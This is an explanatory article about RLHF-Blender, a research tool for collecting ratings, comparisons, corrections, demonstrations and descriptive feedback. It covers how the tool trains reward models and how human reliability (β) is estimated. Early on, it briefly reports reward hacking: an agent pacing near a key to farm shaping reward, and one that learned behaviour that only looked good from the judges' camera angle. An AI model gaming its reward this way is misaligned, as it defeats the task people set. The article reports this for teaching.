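# RLHF-Blender: a research tool for studying different kinds of human feedback in reinforcement learning

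## Reward learning from human feedback and the purpose of RLHF-Blender

RLHF-Blender is open-source research software for collecting several kinds of human feedback on an agent's behaviour and training reward models from them. Yannick Metz and Daniel Keim of the University of Konstanz and David Lindner, Raphaël Baur and Mennatallah El-Assady of ETH Zurich presented a prototype in *RLHF-Blender* (2023), a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The software is named after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an agent on a reward learned from people's feedback instead of one that a programmer wrote by hand.

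### Agents, rewards and the RLHF loop

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the action. Its policy gives the probability of each possible action in every state. A complete run is an episode, a short stretch of a run is a segment, and the return of either is the sum of its rewards. (Researchers often give later rewards less weight, but the examples below leave this out.) Training changes the policy to increase the average return.

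An agent in a small grid world, a room divided into squares, might have the task of fetching a key. It can turn left, turn right, step forward or pick up what is in front of it. A programmer might give it a reward of 1 for picking up the key and 0 for everything else. This reward describes the task correctly but is nearly useless early in training, because an agent that starts by moving at random may take a long time to pick up the key and has nothing to learn from until it does. The programmer might therefore add a reward of 0.1 for every step that ends nearer to the key. In a long enough episode, the agent can then collect more reward by walking back and forth beside the key than by picking it up.

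*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes this failure, known as reward hacking, as a persistent problem with hand-written rewards. The grid world at least has an obvious goal, but for a household robot it is hard to say what the reward formula should contain at all.

RLHF replaces the formula with a reward model learned from human feedback. The software shows a person some of the agent's behaviour, the person gives feedback on it, and a learning algorithm fits the reward model to that feedback. The model is a function, usually a neural network, that predicts how much reward the person would give to a state and action. The agent trains on those predictions as if they were the real reward, which changes its behaviour. The software then shows the person some of the new behaviour, and the process repeats.

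A reward model lets a person judge a small sample of the agent's behaviour at their own pace while the agent trains on behaviour that nobody has reviewed. If the person gave the rewards directly, the agent would have to wait for a rating at every step, and the person would have to give consistent numerical ratings for hours. Researchers can also examine the reward model separately from the agent. In test environments with a built-in reward, called the ground-truth reward, they can hide that reward from the agent and later compare the learned one with it.

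A learned reward can still be wrong. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an agent that learned behaviour that looked good only from the human judges' camera angle. The feedback limits how good the reward model can be, so it matters what people can express through that feedback and how often they make mistakes.

### Five kinds of feedback

The agent might head for the key, make a needless turn halfway, then recover and pick it up. A person watching could respond in at least five ways, and Metz and colleagues based their scheme on these responses.

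The person could give the episode 6 out of 10, or mark the needless turn as bad. This is evaluative feedback, a score or rating for one piece of behaviour. It is easy to learn from, because the reward model can be trained to predict the score directly. However, it is harder for people to score behaviour consistently, because a 6 has no fixed meaning and they tend to judge against what they have come to expect of the agent. A run that earns a 6 in the first hour may earn a 3 once the agent has improved.

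In comparative feedback, a person picks the better of two segments or ranks several, without using a fixed scale. For example, a run that reaches the key after a needless turn ranks above one that never reaches it and below one that goes straight there. People generally find comparing easier than scoring, but each answer carries little information, at most one bit for a choice between two. A reward model trained on so little information can credit the wrong feature of the preferred segment.

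In corrective feedback, the person proposes a better action or path than the one the agent took. Here, the person would go to the moment of the needless turn and enter "step forward" instead. In demonstrative feedback, the person produces an example of good behaviour without needing an attempt by the agent, in this case by steering the agent to the key from the start of the episode. Demonstrations require the person to be able to do the task. This isn't a problem in a grid world, but Metz and colleagues note that it may be infeasible in continuous control, where the agent has to set quantities such as joint movements instead of choosing from a short list of actions.

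In descriptive feedback, a person judges features of the situation rather than a single run. They might highlight the key in the image to show that it matters, or specify a goal state in which the agent is holding it. In principle, a researcher could train the reward model to predict higher rewards wherever those features are present.

When a person uses two or more of these kinds of feedback to teach the same task, it is called multi-type feedback. Learning from it is difficult because a single reward model has to handle different sorts of data, such as a score, a preference and a highlighted key.

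### From a preference to a reward

Comparisons are the best place to see how feedback becomes reward, because the standard method for them is simple. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons. Let $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ be the returns that the reward model predicts for segments A and B. The probability that the person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,[R(A) - R(B)])}$$

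The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably a person's choices follow their underlying reward. If the predicted returns are 5 for segment A and 4 for segment B, a person with β = 1 picks A with probability 0.73. That probability is 0.62 at β = 0.5 and 0.88 at β = 2. At β = 0 the person picks either segment with probability 0.5, and at a very large β they almost always pick A. Only the difference between the returns matters, so returns of 105 and 104 would give the same probabilities.

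Training uses the formula to infer unknown rewards from known choices. The algorithm adjusts the reward model to make the person's actual choices as probable as possible. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability of the choice. With returns of 5 for A and 4 for B and β = 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. In the second case, the algorithm lowers the predicted rewards along A and raises those along B. Each return is a sum of rewards for single steps, so enough comparisons between whole segments can reveal which steps people value. If people consistently prefer segments in which the agent picks up the key, the predicted reward for picking it up will rise.

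The assumed value of β affects what the algorithm infers. If people prefer A to B in 73 of 100 trials, a researcher who assumes β = 1 will conclude that the returns differ by about 1. With β = 2 the inferred difference is about 0.5, and with β = 0.5 it is about 2. This hardly matters when one person gives one kind of feedback, since multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. It matters when the same reward model also learns from demonstrations or ratings, because each kind of feedback has its own error rate and a wrong β gives one kind too much weight.

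### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

A pairwise formula has no obvious place for a demonstration or a correction. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, found one by treating feedback of any kind as a choice. Whatever the person does, there were other things they could have done, and the fact that they did this one is evidence about the reward they have in mind. To interpret a new kind of feedback, a researcher has to specify the set of options $C$ and a rule $\psi$ that turns each option into a path for the agent. The probability of choosing option $c^*$ is then

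$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*)))}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}$$

where $r$ gives the total reward of a path. With two options this is the Bradley-Terry formula again.

For a comparison, the choice set contains the two segments on the screen. For a demonstration, it implicitly contains every path the person could have produced. Jeon and colleagues explain corrections with the example of a robot arm that a person pushes aside as it moves. Here the set contains all the pushes the person could have given, and the rule $\psi$ smoothly bends the arm's original path to pass through the new position. In the grid world, the set would contain all the actions available at the moment of the needless turn, each with the path that follows from it.

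The probability of a choice depends on how many alternatives the person had. Suppose the person demonstrates a path worth 5 when ten other paths, each worth 4, were available. At β = 1, the formula gives that choice a probability of 0.21, compared with 0.73 in a comparison with a single alternative worth 4. Training raises the probability of whatever the person chose, so the less probable demonstration changes the reward model more than the comparison would, provided the demonstrator is as reliable as β implies.

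What a person's choice reveals also depends on what the options have in common. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world in which a robot has to reach a goal and should keep off a rug. When a person compares two paths that both end at the goal, the answer can show that crossing the rug is bad, but it gives no information about the goal. A demonstration shows that the goal is good, because the person is also choosing against all the paths that end somewhere else.

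Even pressing a robot's off button amounts to a preference for the path where it stops over the one where it carries on. Jeon and colleagues similarly treat punishment as a choice of the path the person had expected over the one the robot took. They expect the scheme to cover many kinds of feedback, though not all.

The weak point is that researchers have to guess the choice set for most kinds of feedback. For example, they can treat a correction as a choice among all possible adjustments, or as a comparison between the original path and the improved one. The formula yields different conclusions about the reward in each case, even though the person did the same thing. The learned reward can suffer if the guess leaves out options the person had in mind or includes some that never occurred to them.

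Researchers can combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying the probabilities of the individual pieces, each with its own choice set and β, if the pieces are independent of one another once the reward is fixed. By 2020, this gave them a method for learning one reward from comparisons, corrections and demonstrations together. The method needs a value of β for each kind of feedback, which has to be set separately because it cannot be derived from the mathematics.

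### What was missing in 2023

In practice, researchers used fewer kinds of feedback than the theory allowed. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the most common setup for comparative feedback, and the most studied case in RLHF, is the pairwise comparison of segments that Paul Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. Some work combined different kinds of feedback, but usually only two or three, such as demonstrations to initialize the reward model and comparisons to refine it.

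Assumptions about human error were based on little measurement. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) pointed out that earlier work typically set β to a constant, regardless of the kind or quality of feedback. This assumes that a person is exactly as reliable when steering an agent through a maze as when picking the better of two clips. Ghosal and colleagues argued for fitting β to human data separately for each kind of feedback. Metz and colleagues adopted this argument and added that reliability may also vary with the task, the stage of training and the person.

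Studies that could settle such questions were few and small. Metz and colleagues cite one in which 20 participants taught a robot through several input channels, and another, with 27 participants, on how an agent should phrase its queries. They attribute much of this shortage to a lack of suitable tools. A research group studying several kinds of feedback had to build an interface for each kind, a way to store the answers together and the code to train reward models on them, which takes skills from machine learning, interface design and psychology. Earlier test environments for experiments with people supported only simple feedback and interfaces. RLHF-Blender was meant to combine a configurable interface with a common data format and reward-model training, so that different groups could run comparable experiments.

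Metz and colleagues gave three reasons for wanting diverse feedback. First, different sources can correct each other's biases. A person whose ratings grow harsher as the agent improves will give misleading scores, but their direct comparisons of early and late runs could expose the drift. Second, the most suitable kind of feedback depends on the person, the task and the available input devices. Some people know a task well enough to demonstrate it, while others can only recognise a good result. Third, an agent could choose which kind of feedback to request. Jeon and colleagues had already worked out one rule for this, under which the agent requests the kind it expects to most reduce its uncertainty about the reward.

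All three were reasons to expect a benefit, but the 2023 paper contains no experiment that tests them. It describes a system that was still under development and had not yet been evaluated in a large user study.

RLHF has become more important since then. In the 2025 journal version of their survey, Kaufmann and colleagues say it has played a decisive role in directing the capabilities of large language models towards human objectives, though they still cover control and robotics, where many of the techniques began, most fully. Newer reasoning models are also trained with verifiable rewards, on tasks where a program can check the answer, but Nathan Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers still use large amounts of RLHF on them.

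Researchers have been slower to move beyond one kind of feedback. Binary comparisons were still the established way to gather human feedback at scale when Metz and three co-authors published *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), a study with simulated feedback. According to *MAVRL* (ICML 2026), reward learning typically uses either a single kind of feedback or several kinds whose relative weights researchers set by hand.

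## How the software collects, encodes and uses feedback

RLHF-Blender has three parts: a web interface where people watch recorded behaviour and respond to it, a feedback processor that picks the episodes and converts the responses to a common format, and a link to existing code for training reward models. Metz and colleagues illustrate the interface with BabyAI, a family of small grid worlds much like the key-fetching example above.

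### What the participant does

The participant sees several recorded episodes in a browser. In one, the agent heads for the key, makes a needless turn and recovers. The participant rates this episode with a slider, which the researcher can set to two positions (good or bad) or a finer scale. They then rank it against a few other episodes by dragging them into order. The researcher also sets how many episodes appear in the ranking task, and with two it becomes an ordinary pairwise comparison.

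To correct the turn, the participant moves a playback control to the step where it happened and chooses "step forward" instead. They can also use this control to demonstrate a route to the key from scratch. Finally, they paint over the key in the image with a brush tool to mark it as important. They can mark a region as unimportant in the same way.

To collect a demonstration, the software must run an environment that responds to every move, whereas a rating requires only a video. According to *rlhfblender.data_collection package*, a page of RLHF-Blender's code documentation, the server starts a new copy of the environment, waits for an action, carries it out and returns the result. An action can be a whole number, such as 2 for "step forward", or a list of decimals. The code therefore allows demonstrations even in continuous control, although these are hard for a person to give.

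Researchers can switch a few other interface elements on or off. A scroll bar shows all the stored episodes and marks in colour those that already have feedback or might be especially useful to label. A panel in the corner can show participants an estimate of how good their feedback is, for example by comparing a reward model trained on it with the ground-truth reward. Metz and colleagues included this panel because people get frustrated when their feedback has no visible effect. But showing a score could distort an experiment, since participants may start giving whatever feedback raises it.

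Researchers set all this up without programming. RLHF-Blender's *Setup and Configure Experiments* guide describes a configuration page where they choose an environment, the kinds of feedback and the information to display. They then try out the whole study and save the version that participants will get.

### The standard encoding

Slider positions, ordered lists, replacement actions and painted regions are different kinds of data, so a component called the translator matches each one with the episode or step it refers to and converts it to a common format, the standard encoding. Metz and colleagues based this format on six dimensions of feedback, which *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later expanded to nine.

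Granularity is how much behaviour the feedback covers, from a single state to a segment, an episode or the entire task. The second dimension is whether the person observed the behaviour or generated it. Training code must distinguish the two because generated behaviour does not come from the agent's policy. Feedback is absolute if it concerns one target and relative if it ranks several. It can apply to instances, meaning particular states and actions, or to features, such as the presence of a key.

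The fifth dimension is intent. A person may want to evaluate, instruct or describe, or may not intend to give feedback at all. The last dimension is whether they express the feedback explicitly, as with a slider, or implicitly, as with a glance or a facial expression. A separate model has to turn the raw signal of implicit feedback into a score before the software can encode it. The encoding can also include an estimate of how reliable that extraction was.

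The five responses from the BabyAI session come out as follows.

| Response | Granularity | Observed or generated | Absolute or relative | Instance or feature | Intent | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slider rating | Episode | Observed | Absolute | Instance | Evaluate | Explicit |
| Dragged order | Episode | Observed | Relative | Instance | Evaluate | Explicit |
| Corrected turn | State | Observed state, new action | Absolute | Instance | Instruct | Explicit |
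| Demonstrated route | Segment or episode | Generated | Absolute | Instance | Instruct | Explicit |
| Brushed region | State | Observed | Absolute | Feature | Describe | Explicit |

The correction fits partly into both categories of the second dimension, because the participant saw the state but supplied the action. The record below labels it "observed" because its target is a step of a recorded episode. The field names come from Python code in an appendix to the 2023 paper, but the values are invented.

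```
AbsoluteFeedback
  feedback_id: 17
  feedback_timestamp: 1686650400
  feedback_type:
    intention: instruct
    actuality: observed
    relation: absolute
    content: instance
    granularity: state
  episode_id:
    env_name: BabyAI-Pickup-v0
    benchmark_type: trained
    benchmark_id: 1
    checkpoint_step: 100000
    episode_num: 4
  target: State
    id: 52
    origin: replay
    timestamp: 1686650391
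    reference: (same values as episode_id)
    step: 12
  content: Instruction
    actions: (reference to a state where the agent steps forward)
    goal: None
    optimality: None
```

The `episode_id` block identifies a recording of an agent saved after 100,000 steps of training, and `target` points to step 12 of that recording, where the agent turned. The `content` block holds the correction. It can also hold a goal state and a score for how close to optimal the new action is, but the participant gave neither. A ranking would use a related format, `RelativeFeedback`, which holds a list of episodes instead of one.

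The code differs from the paper's description of the format in a few places. In the paper, an instruction contains an action or a policy, but the code's `actions` field accepts only a reference to a state, segment or episode. The software therefore cannot write "step forward" directly in the field and must save the new behaviour as separate data and refer to it. The code also defines the options "explicit" and "implicit" but gives the record no field for them, so a record cannot show whether a score came from a click or a gaze. The record also lacks the user ID that the paper lists among the metadata, so the software instead distinguishes anonymous participants by keeping separate log files for each.

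### Choosing which episodes to show

The other half of the feedback processor is the sampler, which selects episodes for the participant. Researchers can bypass it and let participants browse the collection themselves. The simplest setting is random sampling, which ignores the quality and variety of the episodes and gives researchers a baseline for evaluating more advanced methods.

Progressive sampling starts with poor or early episodes and moves on to better or later ones, so that the agent appears to be learning. This requires a way to order the episodes, such as by ground-truth reward or by the date an agent produced them. Query-based sampling looks for episodes where feedback would be most useful, such as those where a reward model training in the background still fits the feedback badly. A state machine can switch between sampling methods during a session. For example, it might start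 with random episodes and move to targeted queries once the reward model has some feedback to train on, or change the source of the episodes halfway through.

All of this works in both online and offline modes. In online mode, the agent and the reward model train during the session, and the participant sees new behaviour influenced by their own feedback. In offline mode, the participant responds to episodes the researcher recorded earlier, ideally from agents of different skill levels. Metz and colleagues prefer offline mode because online training may need careful synchronisation and tuning. Reinforcement learning can also take far longer than a person will wait between questions.

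Offline operation also makes experiments easier to compare, since every participant can see the same episodes, but the feedback has no effect on the agent. A participant can correct the needless turn ten times and will still see it in the next episode from the same recorded agent. Progressive sampling partly hides this, but the improvement participants see does not come from their feedback. An offline study is therefore a poor way to find out how people adjust their feedback when an agent responds to it.

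The recordings come from a script described in RLHF-Blender's *Generate Data and Add New Experiments* guide. The script runs either an agent that acts at random or a trained agent at several saved points in its training, such as after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps. By default, it runs ten episodes for the random agent or for each saved point. It stores each episode's data and rewards, along with a video and a thumbnail image.

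### From records to a reward model

RLHF-Blender uses reward models from *imitation*, an open-source Python library. The researcher has to choose a loss function, which measures how badly the model's predictions fit the feedback. The right choice depends on the kind of feedback.

For ratings, Metz and colleagues suggest mean squared error. If the model's predicted rewards for an episode add up to 5, the penalty is 1 when the participant rated it 6 and 16 when the participant rated it 9. For comparisons, the researcher can use the Bradley-Terry penalty from the previous section. A ranking of three episodes contains three pairs, so the researcher can apply the same penalty to each pair. The researcher can also convert the ranks into scores and treat them like ratings.

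A correction can become a comparison in which the corrected behaviour beats the original. If the reward model predicts a reward of 0.2 for the needless turn and 0.1 for stepping forward, the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1 gives the participant's choice a probability of 0.475, and the penalty is 0.74. Training lowers the penalty by raising the predicted reward for stepping forward and lowering the one for turning. This only works if the reward model can give the two actions different rewards. For plain comparisons, Metz and colleagues suggest a simple network that takes single states as input. Such a network would give both actions at step 12 the same reward, because the agent is in the same state either way. Its input would have to include the action or the state that follows.

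Demonstrations can train the policy directly, through supervised learning on the participant's actions, without a reward model. To use them for reward learning, Metz and colleagues propose giving the demonstrated behaviour the highest possible reward. This assumes that the demonstrator makes no mistakes, so if the participant takes a detour on the way to the key, the detour also gets the highest reward. They are less specific about descriptive feedback, suggesting that the brushed region could constrain the reward model or be given to the agent as extra input.

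When participants give several kinds of feedback, the researcher can train one reward model on all of them with a weighted sum of losses:

$$L = w_{\text{rating}} L_{\text{rating}} + w_{\text{comparison}} L_{\text{comparison}} + w_{\text{correction}} L_{\text{correction}} + \dots$$

The weights $w$ are hard to choose because the losses have different scales. In an unweighted sum, the episode rated 9 against a prediction of 5 adds 16, while a comparison that contradicts predicted returns of 5 and 4 adds 1.31. The one rating therefore counts as much as about 12 such comparisons.

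Another option is to train a separate reward model for each kind of feedback and combine their predictions by weighted average or by vote. Scale still affects the average. For a model trained on comparisons, assuming a higher β shrinks the differences between the returns it predicts, which reduces its influence on the average. Voting avoids this problem because it uses only which of two segments each model rates higher, but it discards the size of the difference.

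Metz and colleagues also mention a third approach, Jeon and colleagues' choice formula, which would replace the separate losses with a single one. They leave comparing these approaches to future research.

### The software in 2026

The server is a Python program and the interface runs in the participant's browser, so people can take part from different places while their answers go to a shared database. The software logs participants' actions and feedback, and RLHF-Blender's *Getting Started* guide explains how to export both as a spreadsheet file.

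The stable version of RLHF-Blender's documentation lists three families of environments: Atari games, Minigrid and BabyAI, and SafetyGym. The latest version of RLHF-Blender's front page adds the simulated robots of MuJoCo and MetaWorld, motorway driving in Highway-Env and another driving environment called Dash. Researchers can also register any environment that follows Gymnasium, the usual Python standard for reinforcement learning.

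Training an agent from the feedback is less well documented than collecting it. The front page lists support for reward-model training as a main feature, and the code has modules for it, but the section on training models in the *Getting Started* guide contains only the words "Coming soon". The same is true of the section on live training in the guide to generating data. Someone following the documentation in 2026 can run an offline study and export the results, but has to work out the training from the code. RLHF-Blender's *Changelog* has a single entry, for pre-release 0.2.0, and names Metz as the maintainer.

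The abstract of the 2023 paper lists natural language instructions among the kinds of feedback that the system helps researchers explore, but none of the five kinds worked out in the paper lets a participant type a sentence. The closest feature is in the encoding, which can hold annotations, and verbal comments as metadata. The 2026 documentation still lists the same five kinds, with no text channel. This is a notable omission for a tool meant to cover diverse feedback, since telling an agent "don't turn until you reach the wall" would be an obvious way to correct it.

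### Comparison with other tools

Two older tools had narrower aims and used simpler feedback and interfaces. HIPPO Gym, which Matthew Taylor and colleagues presented in 2021, is a test environment for reinforcement learning experiments with human participants. APReL (2022), by Erdem Bıyık and colleagues, is a library for learning rewards from preferences, with an algorithm that chooses which comparison to ask for next. Both are software for running experiments, not collections of human feedback.

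The closest counterpart to RLHF-Blender is *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), which appeared a few months later. It also has a web interface, a choice of samplers and a standard format for five kinds of feedback. The two tools share only some kinds, including ratings, comparisons and marking parts of an image. In Uni-RLHF, an object detector first draws boxes around everything it recognises, and the annotator only has to remove the irrelevant ones, such as the ladders in an Atari game. This is quicker than brushing but requires a detector for the environment.

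Uni-RLHF also lets annotators compare two segments on each of several attributes, such as a walking robot's speed and posture, and mark important moments in a long episode, such as picking up a key or opening a door. RLHF-Blender supports neither, but it does support corrections and demonstrations, which are not among Uni-RLHF's five kinds of feedback. A researcher studying how well people show an agent what to do, rather than how well they judge it, would have to use RLHF-Blender or extend Uni-RLHF.

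The larger difference is that Yuan and colleagues published feedback data, while the RLHF-Blender paper came with none. Yuan's team hired crowdworkers to label existing recordings and filtered the answers in two rounds. The resulting datasets cover about 15 million steps across 30 tasks. The team found that agents trained on this feedback performed competitively with agents trained on well-designed manual rewards. Yuan and colleagues say APReL's labelling tools work only for low-dimensional tasks.

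Yuan and colleagues criticized RLHF-Blender for not scaling to more environments and for not having been evaluated in a user study. The list of environments has since grown, which weakens the first criticism. Metz and colleagues had already conceded the second in 2023. They added that other researchers had not yet tried the system for their own experiments, and that such experiments might require substantial changes and custom components despite its modular design. The Dash driving environment is a small example, as it needs its own component for demonstrations and corrections in place of the general one.

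## The human factors it was built to study

The choice formula behind most reward learning treats a person as someone with a fixed reward in mind who sometimes slips at random. Two of RLHF-Blender's developers had rejected this picture a year before they presented the software. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argued that the field needs more realistic models of the people who give feedback. (The formula has the shape of the Boltzmann distribution from physics, hence the title.)

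### Random slips and systematic errors

Unlike random slips, systematic errors don't cancel out over enough answers. For example, a participant might judge every segment by its last few seconds. In segment A the agent picks up the key and then wanders about, and in segment B it wanders about and then picks up the key. The returns are equal, but the participant prefers B every time. A hundred more answers would only reinforce this error in the reward model.

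Lindner and El-Assady wanted models of people to be personal, contextual and dynamic. A person's conscientiousness may affect how they judge an agent. A doctor may check a system's output more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. People also learn about the agent as they go, and their energy and motivation change. A single β for everyone leaves all of this out. Their paper lists 18 research questions, half about people and half about the systems that learn from them. RLHF-Blender takes up several of these questions, such as which kind of feedback to request from a particular person and how far to trust the answer.

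They also criticized B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark whose simulated teachers make mistakes, skip some comparisons and give too much weight to what they saw last. They called the benchmark a promising step but objected that its simulated errors weren't based on research on cognitive biases or on human data.

Their own paper is a position statement without experiments. It acknowledges that researchers use simple models because they make learning tractable, and that realistic ones will probably make it harder. Some still prefer the simple version. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) cites the criticism but keeps the formula because it captures how people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) takes a middle course and lets β depend on the context.

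### Six influences on feedback quality

Metz and colleagues broke the problem into six influences. They expect studies with people to isolate three of them: the kind of feedback, the task and the agent's progress in training. An experimenter can assign all three.

The remaining influences are the person's personality, knowledge of the task and mental effort in answering. Metz and colleagues consider these only partly measurable, because a study cannot fully separate them from everything else. Researchers can recruit experts and novices, but the two groups will differ in more than knowledge. Effort also varies with the kind of feedback, so if feedback quality drops when a study replaces ratings with demonstrations, the cause could be the demonstrations themselves or the tiredness they produce.

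Even the effect of training progress takes care to isolate. If every participant sees the early agent first and the trained one last, participants get more practiced and more tired as the agent improves. To separate these effects, some participants would have to see the trained agent first, the reverse of RLHF-Blender's progressive sampling.

### Measuring β with a known reward

The method for measuring reliability comes from *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, by Ghosal and colleagues. They give a person a reward function, ask for feedback that follows it, and find the β that makes the person's responses most probable.

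Suppose a participant compares pairs of segments whose returns differ by 1 under the given reward, and picks the better one 62 times in 100. Solving the preference formula for β gives

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1}\,\ln\frac{0.62}{0.38} \approx 0.49$$

or about 0.5. A hundred answers don't pin it down very well. The usual 95% margin around 62 runs from about 52 to 72, which corresponds to values of β between 0.1 and 0.9.

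The calculation depends on knowing the difference in reward. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) points out that the probability of an answer depends only on β multiplied by this difference, so answers alone cannot separate the two.

Ghosal and colleagues tested calibration on simulated people in a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, where the reward depends on the colours the agent steps on. The simulated people gave demonstrations, compared paths or chose the moment to stop the agent. The researchers fitted β to five responses for each of four known rewards. Reward learning with the fitted β worked about as well as with the true one. When the feedback was very noisy, the fitted β worked much better than the common default of 1.

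They also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. If a person mistakenly picks a segment that is worse by 1, that answer has a probability of 0.27 under the true reward at β = 1, but only 0.007 at β = 5. An algorithm that assumes β = 5 will therefore almost rule out the true reward after one mistake, whereas one that assumes too low a β just takes longer to become confident. Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side. Underestimating β can do more harm when the algorithm also chooses which kind of feedback to request, because it may then overlook the most reliable kind.

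Their simulations partly answer the objection about systematic errors. They gave some simulated people a short-sighted bias and others a tendency to focus on the most intense moments. Fitting β helped in both cases, even though these people did not follow the choice formula for any β. For demonstrations with both biases at once, it cut the average loss from 0.37 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 matches an agent trained on the true reward and 1 matches random behaviour. An algorithm given the exact biases reached 0.05. Fitting β did not help with simulated people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. A lower β makes the algorithm give less weight to a person's feedback, but it doesn't correct for the direction of their errors.

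Reliability also affects which kind of feedback is worth requesting. Demonstrations carry the most information when people are very reliable, but comparisons carry more at low β, even if β is the same for both. An unreliable demonstrator chooses from a huge set of paths, many of which reveal little about the reward. In a comparison, the algorithm can restrict the choice to two paths that differ in an informative way.

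Ghosal and colleagues then ran a study with seven people. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards, and the researchers fitted β on four rewards and tested it on the fifth. They deliberately made demonstrating hard by having the agent move six steps a second and keep sliding in its last direction if the person pressed nothing. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and a count of the steps spent on each colour. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The clearest gain came when the algorithm chose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001).

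The study shows that one default β can fail when one kind of feedback is much harder to give than another. It can't show how large that difference usually is, because the researchers built the difference into the interface. All participants finished the demonstrations before starting the comparisons, so practice may have widened the gap.

A more basic limit of calibration is that it measured how reliably participants followed a table of points for coloured tiles, and they may be less reliable when expressing their own preferences. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that giving people a reward to follow may be difficult in some settings and leave open how best to estimate β without such a reward.

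### Adding the influences together

Calibration produces a β for one person doing one task with one kind of feedback. To extend it to other situations, Metz and colleagues propose treating β as a weighted sum of separate influences:

$$\beta = \alpha_{\text{type}}\beta_{\text{type}} + \alpha_{\text{task}}\beta_{\text{task}} + \alpha_{\text{progress}}\beta_{\text{progress}} + \dots$$

The α values are weights. Metz and colleagues suggest simplifying by setting each one to 1/K, where K is the number of influences, which makes β an average. The software could then adjust its estimate during training by changing only the progress term.

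Adding the influences together doesn't work if one changes the effect of another. The following invented values of β show a case where a harder task degrades demonstrations more than comparisons.

| Kind of feedback | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Demonstration | 2.0 | 0.2 |

In the formula, only the task term changes between the easy task and the hard one, so β has to fall by the same amount in both rows. In the table, it falls by 0.2 for comparisons and 1.8 for demonstrations. Different weights don't help, because they apply equally to both rows. A researcher who used the sum and the other three measured cells to predict β for demonstrations on the hard task would get 1.8, nine times the real value. Even the sum that best fits all four cells gives 0.6 there. Both errors are overestimates, which are more harmful than underestimates.

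This pattern is plausible because a task that demands quick reactions is harder to demonstrate, but people can still compare two recordings of it at their own pace. Ghosal and colleagues make a similar point about bias: someone with wrong beliefs about what the agent's actions do will plan poor demonstrations, but those beliefs don't matter when they compare two finished runs.

Equal weights can also give the wrong β for a person who answers at random. It should be 0 whatever the task, but if the terms are 0 for the person, 2 for the kind of feedback and 1 for the task, their average is 1. Multiplying the terms would solve this case but not the one in the table, where the hard task removes 10% of β in one row and 90% in the other.

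The standard statistical remedy is an interaction term, an extra number for a particular combination of conditions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) found such an interaction in a robot-teaching study with 12 participants. The study varied the prior (the assumptions about the reward that learning starts with) and whether participants received explanations. Each improved the learned reward, and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate gains (p = 0.002). The study measured the quality of the learned reward, not β, but it shows that the effects of different influences on learning from people don't always simply add together.

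Interaction terms require data on combinations of influences, which the sum was supposed to avoid. To estimate one influence properly, a researcher would fix one option, such as the kind of feedback, and average over all the other influences. Metz and colleagues admit that this is generally infeasible, particularly as the number of influences grows. Five kinds of feedback, four tasks and three stages of training make 60 combinations. Collecting 100 answers for each would require 6,000 answers and give estimates as imprecise as the one above, even without considering personality or knowledge. The formula is best treated as a starting assumption to test, and the most useful early studies would look for the interactions it leaves out.

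### The five proposed studies

Metz and colleagues describe five studies that RLHF-Blender could support. The simplest repeats the preference learning of Christiano and colleagues. The researcher switches off everything except the ranking task, limits each ranking to two episodes and trains a reward model on the answers. The main remaining choice is whether the software picks episodes at random or in order of progress. The researcher could then compare the learned reward with the ground-truth reward to check that the software can reproduce a known method before using it to test new ones.

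A study of multi-type feedback would offer participants several kinds at once, such as ratings, rankings and corrections. If participants choose one kind for each episode, researchers can measure which kinds different people prefer. They can't fairly compare the accuracy of each kind, because people may correct only the episodes they understand best. If participants instead give several kinds of feedback on the same episodes, researchers can measure how well the answers agree. This would test the idea that one kind of feedback can expose errors in another.

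The study of human irrationality would vary the kind of feedback, the task, the stage of training and the group of users, and measure β against a ground-truth reward. Later projects could use the results as initial estimates of β when they cannot calibrate every participant.

Continuous calibration follows the same person over time. One calibration at the start can't detect later fatigue or practice, so the sampler would switch to episodes with a ground-truth reward at intervals, or mix them in with the others. Researchers would then measure how β changes during the session. They could also repeat earlier questions to measure consistency, which requires no ground-truth reward. But consistent answers can still be wrong, as they would be for the participant who judges clips by their last few seconds. Participants may also repeat an answer because they remember giving it.

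The last proposal is to vary the explanations shown on the screen, such as a display of what the agent pays attention to, and measure the quality of the feedback along with participants' confidence and satisfaction. Confidence and quality should be measured separately because an explanation could make people more certain without making them more accurate. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a comparable design with a real robot arm. Participants gave corrective demonstrations in response to different kinds of request, including one where the robot first carried out the movement it had learned so far. The study was designed to test whether explanations led to more useful demonstrations and less mental effort.

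### From trade-offs to predictions

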